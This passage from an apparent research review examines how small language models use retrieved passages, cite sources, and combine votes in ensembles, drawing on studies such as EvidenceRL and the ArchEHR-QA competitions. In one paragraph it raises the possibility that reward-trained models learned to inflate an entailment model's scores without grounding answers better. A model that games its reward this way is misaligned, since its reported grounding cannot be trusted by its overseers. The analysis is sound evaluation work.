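Such accidental matches were probably common. The passages came from a random sample of about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia, so the main article on a question's subject was usually missing. Pandey's best search method ranked passages by relevance to the question, and its top 20 included one containing the answer for only about 34 per cent of the questions. Searching for the answer's words found one for 76 per cent. So for more than half of the 756 questions, no passage containing the answer ranked in the top 20. Pandey acknowledges the problem and found that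 removing the lowest-scoring 15 per cent of passages hardly changed the results, but removing so few would leave most of the accidental matches in place.

In 24 per cent of its failures, the 7B model declined to answer, usually because it could not find the answer in the text. Refusing, though counted as a failure, was correct if the passage only mentioned the right name in passing, and a system that requires citations should encourage it.

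The scoring was also strict, since a reply had to match the expected answer exactly, apart from details such as capital letters and punctuation. When the question asked for the capital of Australia, "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong. Accepting such replies would raise the 7B model's score from 14.6 to about 21 per cent.

The wording of the prompt explains much less. Pandey tried three prompts on the 3B model with 200 questions, including one that let it ignore the passages and rely on its own knowledge. The model scored between 9.0 and 12.5 per cent with these prompts, and 19.5 per cent without passages. The search results contained the answer to about 70 of the questions. The model got 27 per cent of those right with the standard prompt and the passages, and 37 per cent without them. The difference is only seven questions,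 but it suggests that even relevant passages can distract a small model.

*Search, Do not Guess* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers gave Qwen3 1.7B the evidence that Qwen3 32B had gathered for 926 questions it had answered correctly, and the small model got 74.7 per cent of them right. This was an easier test than Pandey's, because the evidence had already been good enough for the larger model, which had also condensed the search results into short summaries. The paper compares this result with a score of 47.9 per cent without the evidence, but that score comes from a trained version of the model on a different set of questions.

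*Models for minimalist RAG* (Subramanian, Gungor and Elango, 2026) also reports a far higher score for one of Pandey's models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, which correctly answered 51.4 per cent of the questions from Natural Questions when given a context. But Pythia 1B, an older and weaker model, scored 66.9 per cent in the same test and close to zero in some others. Such large differences suggest that the scores depend heavily on the format of the output.

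Giving the same model sources can raise its accuracy in one test and lower it in another. In Kumar's tests of EdgeJury, five passages raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 points. In Pandey's test, where the model had to write its own answers, search results lowered its accuracy from 24.0 to 17.5 per cent.

Small models can use a short text that clearly answers the question, but they are easily distracted when the answer is mixed in with other passages. Adding more text can make this worse. When Subramanian and colleagues raised the number of passages from five to ten, their own 1-billion-parameter model's average quality score fell from 0.654 to 0.466 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer should probably look for two or three good passages instead of supplying ten.

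### Citing in lightweight hosted models

The most detailed results on citing come from Zhang and colleagues, who had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions with word-for-word quotes. GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are lightweight hosted models of undisclosed size, so their results are only a rough guide to how well a model with 3 or 8 billion parameters would cite.

The table shows results for eight of the models at each stage of the claim funnel, as percentages of the claims each model made. The last column also counts claims whose missing evidence the judge model found elsewhere in the text given to the model that made the claim.

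| Model | Has a citation | Has a word-for-word quote | Quotes fully support it | Supported after adding missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
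| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1 | 55.2 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

GPT-5 mini ranked first of the fourteen models, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that small models fail at this task. Lightweight models appear at both ends of the table, so size alone can't explain the results. Reasoning before answering may help, since GPT-4.1 mini is the only model that can't do it. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash reasoned first and still scored badly.

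GPT-4.1 mini made 570 claims. Of these, 283 had a citation and 207 had at least one quote that appeared in the source. The quotes fully supported 75 claims, partly supported 106 and did not support 26. The largest drop was from 570 claims to 283, because the model tended to leave its citations to the end of an answer. But even when each citation was counted for up to five preceding claims, only 63 per cent of claims had a genuine quote. About a third of the model's 450 quotes did not match the source.

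Claude Haiku 4.5 failed in a similar way. It often ended an answer with an uncited summary, and 31 per cent of its quotes did not match the source. A program can detect both faults and prompt the model to try again.

The figures in the last column are probably too low for these weaker models, because the judge looked for missing evidence only when a claim had a genuine quote that partly supported it. For GPT-4.1 mini, that excluded the 363 claims without a genuine quote, many of which may have had support in the guidelines.

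### Why does Claude Opus 5 score so low?

Claude Opus 5 had the opposite problem. All 1,065 of its quotes passed the search, and 645 of its 658 claims had at least one quote. But the quotes fully supported only 244 claims, or 37.1 per cent of the total. They partly supported another 399 and did not support the other 2. In 347 cases, the claim included a detail missing from the quote, such as the twelfth week of pregnancy in the aspirin example. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the quote.

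Most of the missing details were in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had received, but the model had quoted too little of the text. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, found evidence for 316 more claims, which brings the total to 560 of 658, or 85.1 per cent. This figure is less certain than the 37.1 per cent, because the judge both searched for the evidence and decided whether it was enough.

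Quotes fully supported 79 per cent of GPT-5 mini's quoted claims and 38 per cent of Claude Opus 5's. Sentence length explains about a third of that gap. More than half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had at least 35 words, compared with 11 per cent of GPT-5 mini's. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5 mini, but kept its own rate of support at each length, its quotes would have fully supported about 51 per cent of its quoted claims.

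The exact score also varies between runs. Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4 and 43.2 per cent in two repeats, so its published score of 37.1 per cent is the lowest of the three. GPT-4.1 mini stayed between 12.3 and 13.5 per cent, and GPT-5 mini between 78.3 and 81.8 per cent.

A clearer prompt helps with incomplete quotes. When Zhang and colleagues told the models that the quotes must support every point in a sentence, most models gave quotes that supported their sentences better, while the share of claims with a citation hardly changed. A developer could add this instruction and also ask for short sentences with one fact each.

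### Rewarding a model for using evidence

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to give answers that fit the evidence. The model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The score is

reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

The format score is 1 if a program can read the output and 0 otherwise. The correctness score compares the answer with the known one. For grounding, an entailment model takes each piece of evidence and calculates the probability that it entails the reasoning in the output minus the probability that it contradicts that reasoning. The grounding score is the result furthest from zero, positive or negative, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

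The main test used 1,000 records of intensive-care patients with heart disease. Each model proposed five diagnoses in order of likelihood and gave its reasons. The F1 score covers the model's top three diagnoses and falls with both wrong and missed diagnoses. The grounding score in the table is an average over all the evidence, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Model and training | F1 | Grounding |
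|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, no extra training | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, copying worked examples | 49.1 | 34.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained to prefer grounded answers | 38.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, reward for correctness and format | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, full reward | 54.5 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no extra training | 51.3 | 46.9 |

With the full reward, the 3-billion-parameter model outperformed an untrained 70-billion-parameter model. It did even better without the grounding reward, so its advantage did not come from learning to use evidence. The grounding reward raised grounding by about 21 points but lowered accuracy by 3 points. The comparison with the larger model is also uneven, because only the small model had been trained on 3,700 similar cases.

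Copying worked examples made the 3B model more accurate but lowered its grounding. It reduced grounding almost to zero for the three Gemma models in the test. A model can learn the form of a well-supported answer from examples without learning to check that the evidence fits.

In law, training did much less to close the gap with larger models. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 42.7 to 50.4 per cent on four-option bar exam questions, while the 70B model scored 82.1 per cent without this training. The paper gives the number of test questions as 173, but the percentages and margins of error fit 117. If 117 is correct, the 3B model answered only nine more questions correctly after training, which could easily be chance. The medical task may suit this kind of training better because a limited number of heart conditions recur across patients.

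The same entailment model rewarded grounding during training and measured it afterwards, so the trained models might have learned to raise its scores without grounding their answers better. Tamo and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a different entailment model. The share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported by evidence still rose for all five trained models, by between 1 and 16 points. Llama 3.2 3B had gained 30 points under the original entailment model, so part of its improvement was probably specific to that model's scoring. Tamo and colleagues also scored how well the reasoning fit the evidence, not citations, so a reader would still have to find the relevant part of the patient's record.

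### Teaching a small model to search

Liu and colleagues found that a small model searched less often than a large one, although it should search more because it stores fewer facts. Given a Wikipedia search tool and questions from HotpotQA, Qwen3 1.7B searched 1.7 times per question and Qwen3 32B searched 3.0 times. The small model often answered from memory and got the facts wrong.

Training the small model to imitate the large one's successful runs helped only a little. The large model had answered parts of many questions from memory, and the small model learned to do the same without having the same knowledge. Liu and colleagues then trained the small model only on the runs in which the large model had looked up every fact. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer.

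| Model | HotpotQA | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, no extra training | 42.3 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, imitating ordinary runs | 47.9 | 1.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, imitating runs that always searched | 57.6 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3 8B, no extra training | 58.2 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3 32B, no extra training | 60.3 | 3.02 |

The trained 1.7B model nearly matched the 8B model here but scored lower on harder research tasks, reaching 10.0 on BrowseComp-Plus compared with 16.0 for the 8B model. When one search in ten returned nothing useful, the trained model's score dropped by 2.3 points, compared with 12.1 for the untrained model.

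Letting the small model decide when to search did not work. When Liu and colleagues had it answer just 5 per cent of search queries from memory, those on which it was most confident, its score fell by 4.8 points. The 32B model lost 0.3 points under the same rule. Searching every time also gives an ensemble that must cite sources a document to cite for every answer.

Every time the 1.7B model searched, the much larger Qwen3 32B read the results and summarised them for it. These agents would probably perform worse for a developer without a large model. Liu and colleagues also scored only the final answers. An agent that cites would have to point to the original page, because a summary may contain mistakes.

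### Models trained to quote

The French company Pleias built two models specifically to quote their sources, one with 350 million parameters and one with about 1.2 billion. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, describe how they made 3.1 million training examples:

1. A language model with 12 billion parameters reads a random excerpt from a collection of freely usable texts and writes a question that it could answer.
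2. A search on that question fetches up to ten excerpts, usually including the original one.
3. Another version of the 12-billion-parameter model writes out an analysis of the question and the sources, followed by an answer with quotes.
4. A program removes faulty examples.

The small models train on the results and learn to put each quote in a Wikipedia-style reference tag next to the claim it supports.

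Several details of the training data are meant to prevent bad citations. Early models trained on a fixed number of sources sometimes invented the missing ones when given fewer, so the team varied the number from one to ten. They shuffled the sources in half the examples, because the most useful one otherwise tended to come first. In about 5 per cent of examples, they swapped in an unrelated question to teach the model to refuse. This only partly worked. When asked who Magnus Carlsen's wife was, with sources that never mentioned her, the model wrote about the chess player's life instead of refusing.

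Langlais and colleagues report that both models beat others with fewer than 4 billion parameters on HotpotQA and a similar test, and came close to models with 7 to 8 billion. However, the grader was a version of Gemma 3, and it may have favoured answers in a familiar style because Gemma 3 models had also written the training data.

Their errors also seem to differ from those of larger models. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both failed on 864 of the test questions, and the 350-million-parameter model at least partly solved 407 of these. That could make it useful in an ensemble, although the two larger models could still outvote it.

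The benchmarks score only the answers, so they don't measure how often the models quote correctly. Unlike GopherCite, the Pleias models can misquote a source, so a program still has to check each quote. Pleias also shortened the quotes in the training data to the relevant part. This makes them quicker to read, but the results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that short quotes often leave out a detail the claim needs.

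Subramanian and colleagues counted accurate quotes from a model of about this size. Their B1ade-1B, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, was rewarded only for how closely its answer matched a reference answer. It mentioned a source in 42.4 per cent of its replies, compared with 36.9 per cent of the training examples. They argue that this behaviour emerged because careful reading leads to better answers. A simpler explanation is that the reward counts shared words and more than a third of the training examples mention a source, so phrases such as "according to the passage" could earn a reward directly. They acknowledge that the original Llama model may already have behaved this way.

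Most of these mentions would do little to help a reader check the answer. Only 2.8 per cent of B1ade-1B's replies named a specific passage, and 9.8 per cent included a direct quote. Only 38.8 per cent of the quotes were accurate.

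## Is a source more reliable when several models cite it?

If several models recall the same reference from memory, the work nearly always exists. Agreement is much less informative when the models choose from passages in their input. In the published comparisons, voting on which passages to cite raised the score by at most about three points, and in one test lowered it by 11. These experiments measured how well the models chose sources, not whether their answers were true. Most of the models tested are large or of undisclosed size.

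### Titles that several models recall

Naser's audit of 69,557 references also recorded how many of the ten commercial models cited each title. The models had no search tool, and a title counted as a match if its reference was close enough to a record in a database of academic papers.

| Models that gave the title | Titles that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 87.4% |
| 3 | 91.8% |
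| 4 | 92.1% |
| 5 or more | 97% |

Of the titles that three or more models gave, 95.6 per cent matched. An invented title could be almost any plausible string of words, so two models will rarely invent the same one. A real title may appear many times in the text that several models trained on. Voting on questions with many possible answers works for the same reason, because the votes for wrong answers are split among many options and those for the right answer are not.

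Most of the improvement comes from the second model. If a program kept only the titles that at least two models gave, between 87.4 and 95.6 per cent of them would match. Requiring a third model adds at most 8 points and discards more titles.

Running one model repeatedly works about as well. Naser gave each model the same prompt three times. Titles that a model produced in only one run matched 28.6 per cent of the time, while those it produced in two or three runs matched 88.9 per cent of the time. A developer without enough computer memory for several models could use this method instead, but a model that has learned a false reference may repeat it in every run.

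### Is the gain really 5.8-fold?

Naser reports that agreement among three models is a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting a single model, a figure obtained by dividing 95.6 per cent by 16.5 per cent. But the 16.5 per cent covers only the titles that no other model gave. Someone who relied on one model would also receive the titles it shares with other models, which are mostly real. Across the whole collection, 40,529 of the 69,557 references matched, or 58.3 per cent, and agreement among three models is a 1.6-fold improvement on that rate. GPT-5 mini, the most accurate of the ten models, reached 88.6 per cent on its own.

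The 1.6-fold figure is only approximate, because the overall rate includes a title every time a model gives it, while the agreement rates include each title once. A better test, which Naser does not report, would compare all the titles on one model's list with the titles on that list that other models also give. His 3.1-fold gain from repetition has the same weakness, because its baseline is also the leftover titles.

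Some of the agreement may come from the prompts. In part of the experiment, every model chose five papers from the same list of candidates on a topic. Models choosing from one list will often pick the same titles, and those titles are real whether or not the models agree. Naser does not report excluding these prompts from the agreement rates.

They must have produced a substantial share of the references. When the models had to recall papers without a list, at most 45 per cent of their references matched. Even if every reference chosen from a list matched, the lists would have to supply a share *c* of the collection large enough that

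0.45 × (1 − *c*) + *c* = 0.583

which gives *c* = 0.24. At least 24 per cent of the references therefore came from prompts with a list. The agreement rates for references recalled purely from memory could be lower than the published ones.

Misworded titles also exaggerate the contrast between sources that several models cite and sources that only one cites. A real title with a few wrong words can look like one that no other model gave, and it may not match the database. More than half of the references that Naser classed as invented were probably real works with small errors. Agreement therefore partly measures how accurately the models reproduce titles.

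### What the agreement filter discards

Requiring agreement between models removes real references along with invented ones. Naser gives only the match rates, but a hypothetical example shows how large the loss could be. Suppose a group of models produces 1,000 different titles, of which 800 come from one model and 200 from several. If 16.5 per cent of the single-model titles and 90 per cent of the shared ones are real, requiring agreement keeps 180 real titles and discards 132. It removes almost all the invented titles but loses 42 per cent of the real ones.

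The loss is large when models' lists have little in common. To measure the overlap between two models, Naser divided the number of titles both gave by the number at least one gave. For most pairs, the overlap was between 0.15 and 0.25. If two lists are the same length, an overlap of 0.2 means that each model shares only a third of its titles with the other.

Models from the same family overlap more. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano had an overlap of 0.54, so they shared about 70 per cent of their titles. Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick shared nearly half. Agreement within a family is probably weaker evidence than agreement between families, because related models are more likely to have learned the same mistake. How much weaker it is remains unknown, because Naser did not report separate match rates for the two cases.

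The filter also favours famous works. Even before filtering, the real papers that the models cited had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Between 77 and 92 per cent were free to read, compared with roughly half of published research. Several models are most likely to cite the same paper when many other texts mention it, so requiring agreement probably strengthens this preference. This may not matter to a student who wants the classic papers on a subject, but a doctor looking for last year's trial would lose the most useful results.

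Agreement on a title doesn't show that the work supports a claim. Naser asked for important papers on a topic, so there was no particular claim to support. Five models could all recall a well-known textbook that never mentions the fact in question. Future models could even agree on a work that doesn't exist, because they may train on published papers in which Zhao and colleagues found many invented references.

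A program that can search a database should look up each title before counting how many models cite it. The lookup can keep a real but obscure reference from being discarded because only one model cited it. Agreement is more useful when the program works offline, or for deciding which titles to check first.

### Voting on supplied passages

When models cite numbered passages, the program already knows which passages exist. Agreement can then help it decide which ones are relevant.

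Suppose that three members each cite a relevant passage with probability 0.7 and an irrelevant one with probability 0.1, independently of each other. If the program keeps whatever at least two of them cite, a relevant passage survives with probability

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.441 + 0.343 = 0.784

and an irrelevant one with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

The usual score for such a selection is again F1. If *G* passages are relevant and the program keeps *K* passages, *T* of them relevant, then

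F1 = 2*T* / (*K* + *G*)

The last column of the table applies this formula to the average results for a document with 10 relevant and 20 irrelevant passages.

| What the program keeps | Relevant passages kept | Irrelevant passages kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one member cites | 70% | 10% | 74 |
| What any of the three cites | 97.3% | 27.1% | 77 |
| What at least two cite | 78.4% | 2.8% | 85 |
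| What all three cite | 34.3% | 0.1% | 51 |

The two-of-three rule does best here, as expected from the jury theorem, because each member cites more than half of the relevant passages and less than half of the irrelevant ones. If each member found only 40 per cent of the relevant passages, the vote would keep 35.2 per cent of them, while accepting every passage cited by at least one member would keep 78.4 per cent. Developers therefore need to know how many relevant passages their models miss before they choose a rule.

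The program should count votes for each pairing of a claim with a passage. In the Mont Blanc example, four of the five members name Balmat and Paccard, but only A and B cite passage 1. Requiring two citations would keep passage 1 and remove the bad citations from C and E, while requiring three would leave the right answer without a source. Member D's citation of passage 5 should not enter this count, because D attached it to a different claim. If all five members had cited passage 5 for Saussure, their agreement would show only that the passage is relevant, since its account of the climb is wrong.

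### Evidence votes in the ArchEHR-QA competitions

The best tests of such votes come from ArchEHR-QA, a competition held in 2025 and 2026. Systems answer patients' questions about a hospital stay from the numbered sentences of a clinical note. The organisers, Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), report in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task* that 29 teams submitted 75 systems in 2025. In 2026, one task was to find the sentences needed to answer a question, and another was to link each sentence of a finished answer to its evidence. The F1 scores below count only essential sentences for the finding task and correct links for the linking task.

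Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026) had a model write several possible answers with citations before it decided which sentences were essential. They ran this in seven configurations, using GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and took a vote. Jonker, Christiansen and colleagues (*BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026) combined hosted models from different companies. In the 2025 competition, Nagy, Nyerges and colleagues (*SzegedAI at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, 2025) ran Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight hosted model, with five slightly different prompts.

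| Team and task | Members | Votes needed | F1 with voting | F1 without voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvan and colleagues, finding | Seven configurations of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 4 of 7 | 62.9 | 59.7 (best single submission) |
| Jonker and colleagues, finding | Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 3 | 58.8 | 56.0 (one Grok model) |
| Jonker and colleagues, linking | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 of 3 | 81.5 | 81.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
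| Nagy and colleagues, finding | Gemini 1.5 Flash with five prompts | 3 of 5 | 44.9 | 56.2 (one prompt) |

The 2026 figures are official test results from 47 cases for finding evidence and 147 for linking it. A gain of about three points on 47 cases could be partly luck. Jonker and colleagues also did not submit each member separately, so their comparison doesn't show whether the ensemble beat its best member. The linking ensemble took first place but scored only 0.3 points higher than a single model. Jonker and colleagues conclude that such gains don't justify the extra cost in a working clinical system. That objection is weaker for an ensemble whose members already answer the question and cite passages, because counting their citations requires no further model calls.

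Nagy and colleagues tested their vote on the 20 development cases, which the organisers supplied for building and tuning systems. The vote kept 40 per cent of the essential sentences, compared with 56 per cent for the single prompt, and a slightly larger share of the sentences it kept was wrong. They don't give separate scores for the other four prompts, which may have been weaker.

They also trained a conventional classifier to combine the outputs of several Gemini methods with simple features of the text, such as words shared by the question and the sentence. In development, it scored 67.2, compared with 58.7 for a single prompt that wrote a cited answer directly. On the official test, the classifier scored 47.2 and the single prompt scored 47.0. Twenty cases were evidently too few to learn a reliable way of combining the methods.

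### Why does voting help so little?

*UNIBUC-SD at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Ghinea and Rîncu, 2025) shows how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting. The system combined Gemma 3 27B with two versions of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, using different prompts. All are open models that ran on one desktop graphics card, but they exceed the 10-billion-parameter limit for small models. The published counts cover 138 essential and 239 irrelevant sentences from the development cases, excluding those labelled supplementary. The F1 scores below are calculated from these counts, so they differ from the official scores.

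| Member or rule | Essential sentences kept | Irrelevant sentences kept | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 102 | 94 | 61.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, prompt A | 64 | 40 | 52.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, prompt B | 96 | 89 | 59.4 |
| At least two of the three | 91 | 65 | 61.9 |
| The same rule with independent members | 97 | 54 | 67.1 |

The last row is calculated from each member's own rates, assuming the members err independently. Such a group would have beaten Gemma alone by 6 points, but the real group beat it by less than 1 point. The members tended to miss the same essential sentences and keep the same irrelevant ones. Ghinea and Rîncu found that medical terms and explanatory language could make an irrelevant sentence look useful. They also chose these three models after trying other combinations on the same 20 cases, so even the small gain may not carry over to new patients.

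### Keeping a source that only one member cites

Irankhah and Fodeh (2026), in *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, got better results by keeping every sentence that any member chose. Their members were o3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, all large hosted models. The development cases contained 121 essential sentences, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Rule | Sentences kept | Essential ones among them | F1 |
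|---|---|---|---|
| "Majority" of three models | 70 | 51 | 53.4 |
| Any of three models | 119 | 77 | 64.2 |
| Any of four models | 161 | 88 | 62.4 |

Irankhah and Fodeh's "majority" rule may have required more than a majority. They define the threshold as half the number of votes, rounded up, plus one, so if three models cast one vote each, all three must agree. Their result is therefore weak evidence against an ordinary two-of-three vote.

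Adding sentences first raised F1 and then lowered it, because an extra group of sentences raises F1 only if the share of essential ones among them is more than half the current F1. Moving from the "majority" rule to keeping every sentence that any model chose added 49 sentences, of which 26 (53 per cent) were essential, well above the 27 per cent needed. Adding a fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, brought in another 42, but only 11 (26 per cent) were essential. This was below the 32 per cent now needed, so F1 dropped.

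This also means that adding a citation can raise F1 even if the citation is more likely wrong than right. A few irrelevant sentences may not harm the answer a model writes from the selected sentences, but a person checking that answer has to read them all. A developer could pass every selected sentence to the model and show the reader only those with more votes.

Irankhah and Fodeh raised the score to 65.3 with a final step they describe as filtering out doubtful sentences. But this version kept 179 sentences, 60 more than before, and filtering alone cannot add any, so something else must have changed. On the official test, this version scored 61.9. They also say their ensembles consistently beat single models, but they report no single-model score for finding evidence.

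A threshold between the extremes can work better than either. For the linking task, Arvan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on each case. Requiring three votes instead of four raised the share of correct links found by 4.2 percentage points and lowered the share of kept links that were correct by 2.4 points. F1 rose by 1.3 points on the development cases. The three-vote rule scored 79.8 on the official test, but they report no score for a single run, so the benefit of repeating runs is unknown.

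There is little evidence on how the number of members affects an ensemble. Apart from the DeepSeek-R1 test, the closest comparison comes from Jonker and colleagues, whose four-member linking ensemble scored 81.3 and whose three-member one scored 81.5. The four members were two models with two prompts each, so the ensembles differed in their models as well as in their number of members.

### What small open models add

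Ghinea and Rîncu also tried trios that included small models. When Gemma 2 9B replaced one of the two Mistral versions, the vote kept 87 essential and 64 irrelevant sentences, for an F1 of 60.2. That is slightly lower than the F1 of either their chosen trio or Gemma 3 27B alone.

Another trio of models, all with extra medical training, included one with 8 billion parameters. The trio's vote scored 48.0, while its best member scored 49.0. Keeping every sentence in the notes would have scored 53.6, so neither the vote nor any single member was useful for selecting sentences.

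Small models also caused practical problems. When Ghinea and Rîncu asked for all the relevant sentences at once, models often explained their choices sensibly but returned the wrong sentence numbers. Asking about one sentence at a time was more consistent, but with about 21 sentences per case and three models in the ensemble, it required around 64 model calls per question. Some smaller models also responded to these single-sentence questions with reasoning but no yes or no. The program counted these replies as "not relevant", so a formatting failure became a vote against the sentence. It would be safer to treat such a reply as an abstention and ask again.

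*UTSA-NLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* describes a system that asks a model several times which sentences matter and keeps those that get enough votes. An 8-billion-parameter model chose relevant sentences better than one with 70 billion, and the team reports that repeated runs with a vote threshold made the choices more reliable. One model with a good prompt can also compete with more elaborate combinations. In *CogStack-KCL-UCL at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Agarwal, Searle and colleagues came fifth overall with Gemma 3 12B, which selected the evidence and then wrote the answer in a separate step. The trained combination by Nagy and colleagues came eleventh.

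## Does requiring citations make the group's answers more accurate?

Requiring citations can make a group's answers more accurate, mainly because a program can then reject answers that the cited sources don't support. Just telling models to cite has small and inconsistent effects. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures either effect in a group of small models, so the evidence comes from separate studies of citing and of groups.

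Suppose a developer replaces one small model that answers from memory with five that read documents and cite them, and accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Four changes could explain the gain:

- The models have documents to read.
- The instruction to cite changes how they answer.
- The program discards answers whose citations fail a check.
- Five models vote, where one used to answer alone.

Comparing the old system with the new one can't show which of these changes helped.

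### The effect of the documents

Giving models documents can by itself raise accuracy, as it did in Kumar's tests of EdgeJury, or lower it. Pandey tried three search methods on four small models in a pilot with 200 questions, and every model did better with no passages.

The choice of documents can matter more than the choice of models. *Revisiting RAG Ensemble* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied combinations of systems that answer from retrieved documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) and scored answers by their word overlap with a reference answer. Pooling the top five documents from each of three search methods gave an average score of 40.2 over six subject areas, compared with 25.6 for the best single method. That single-method score may be unusually low, because small models with an ordinary search scored between 31.6 and 35.6 on the same subjects elsewhere in the paper.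 Even so, a developer who adds models and improves the search at the same time could easily credit the models with a gain that came from the search.

### Does the instruction to cite help?

A controlled test would give one model the same documents with and without a request to cite, and ignore the citations when grading. *SelfCite* (2025) comes close. It compares two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same questions and answers, with citations included in the answers for only one of them. On five tests with long documents, the citing model averaged 69.6 and the other 67.6. More than half of the difference came from summaries of government reports, and the citing model scored a point lower on one test. The two averages also come from different research teams, so a difference in grading could explain a gap this small.

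In the paper, Llama 3.1 8B without this training scored 60.2 without citations and 71.7 with them. These scores also come from different teams, and the gain is so much larger than the other one that the test should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

Improving the citations barely improved the answers. Further training raised the F1 score of the citing model's citations from 73.8 to 77.9, but its answer accuracy rose only from 69.6 to 69.8.

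Training a model to cite can also make its answers less accurate, as *C²-Cite* (2026) reports from a comparison with training on the same data without citations. The paper suggests that citation markers disrupt the patterns a model learned earlier, because a passage number alone gives the model little information. Its method adds information about the context of each marker, and removing that information lowered accuracy on the QAMPARI questions from 13.8 to 8.5.

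A comparison can also be misleading if the models ignore the instruction to cite. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* and found that models left out citations on yes/no questions, which inflated their scores. The advantage disappeared once the software enforced citations. Researchers who only ask for citations may therefore be grading many answers that have none.

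All of these results come from single models, and most involve training, while developers usually just add an instruction to the prompt. Requiring citations could plausibly raise or lower accuracy by a few points, so developers should measure the effect on their own questions.

### Counting only the votes that pass

Rejecting answers with bad citations should have a larger effect. Suppose each member of an ensemble is right 60 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. A check passes 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. For one member, the share of questions with a right answer that passes is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the share with a wrong answer that passes is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The member still answers 60 per cent of the questions, and it is right on

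0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 80 per cent

of them. If three members' answers pass, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. Five unchecked votes reach only 68 per cent.

The number of answers that pass varies from question to question. The next table takes this into account and breaks ties at random.

| System | Questions answered | Right, out of those answered |
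|---|---|---|
| One member, no check | 100% | 60% |
| Five members, no check | 100% | 68% |
| One member, checked | 60% | 80% |
| One member, run again if the check fails, up to five runs | 99% | 80% |
| Five members, only passing votes count | 99% | 87% |

A single model can therefore achieve most of the gain by trying again whenever its citation fails. This raises accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent and takes fewer than two runs per question on average. An ensemble of five adds another 7 points but always takes five runs. Both figures assume that runs are independent, including repeated runs of the same model, but a model that misreads a passage once may well misread it again.

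The check improves accuracy because it passes 80 per cent of right answers but only 30 per cent of wrong ones. This multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, which turns odds of 3 to 2 into 4 to 1. If it passed right and wrong answers equally often, it would only reduce the number of answers. The wrong answers that pass are not all the checker's mistakes, because a source that is wrong can fully support a wrong answer.

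The check also has to compare the answer with the cited text. *Cite Pretrain* (2025) describes a version of Qwen2.5 7B that learned to name sources from memory. In 6.2 per cent of the test cases, it cited the correct source but gave the wrong answer. A program that checked only whether the model cited the right document would pass all of these answers.

### Should a program reject, repair or remove?

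A check that accepts only exact quotes can throw away good votes, because Yeginbergen and colleagues found that models often get a few words of a quote wrong. They used a program to replace each inexact quote with the most similar text in the cited document, if the two were similar enough. They scored how well the quotes matched the evidence that annotators had marked, on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen3 8B, the score rose from 12.8 to 61.9 on general questions and from 6.2 to 24.2 on biomedical ones. For Gemma 3 12B, it rose on the general questions but fell from 28.8 to 20.9 on the biomedical ones. A program could repair a quote this way and then check whether the corrected text supports the answer.

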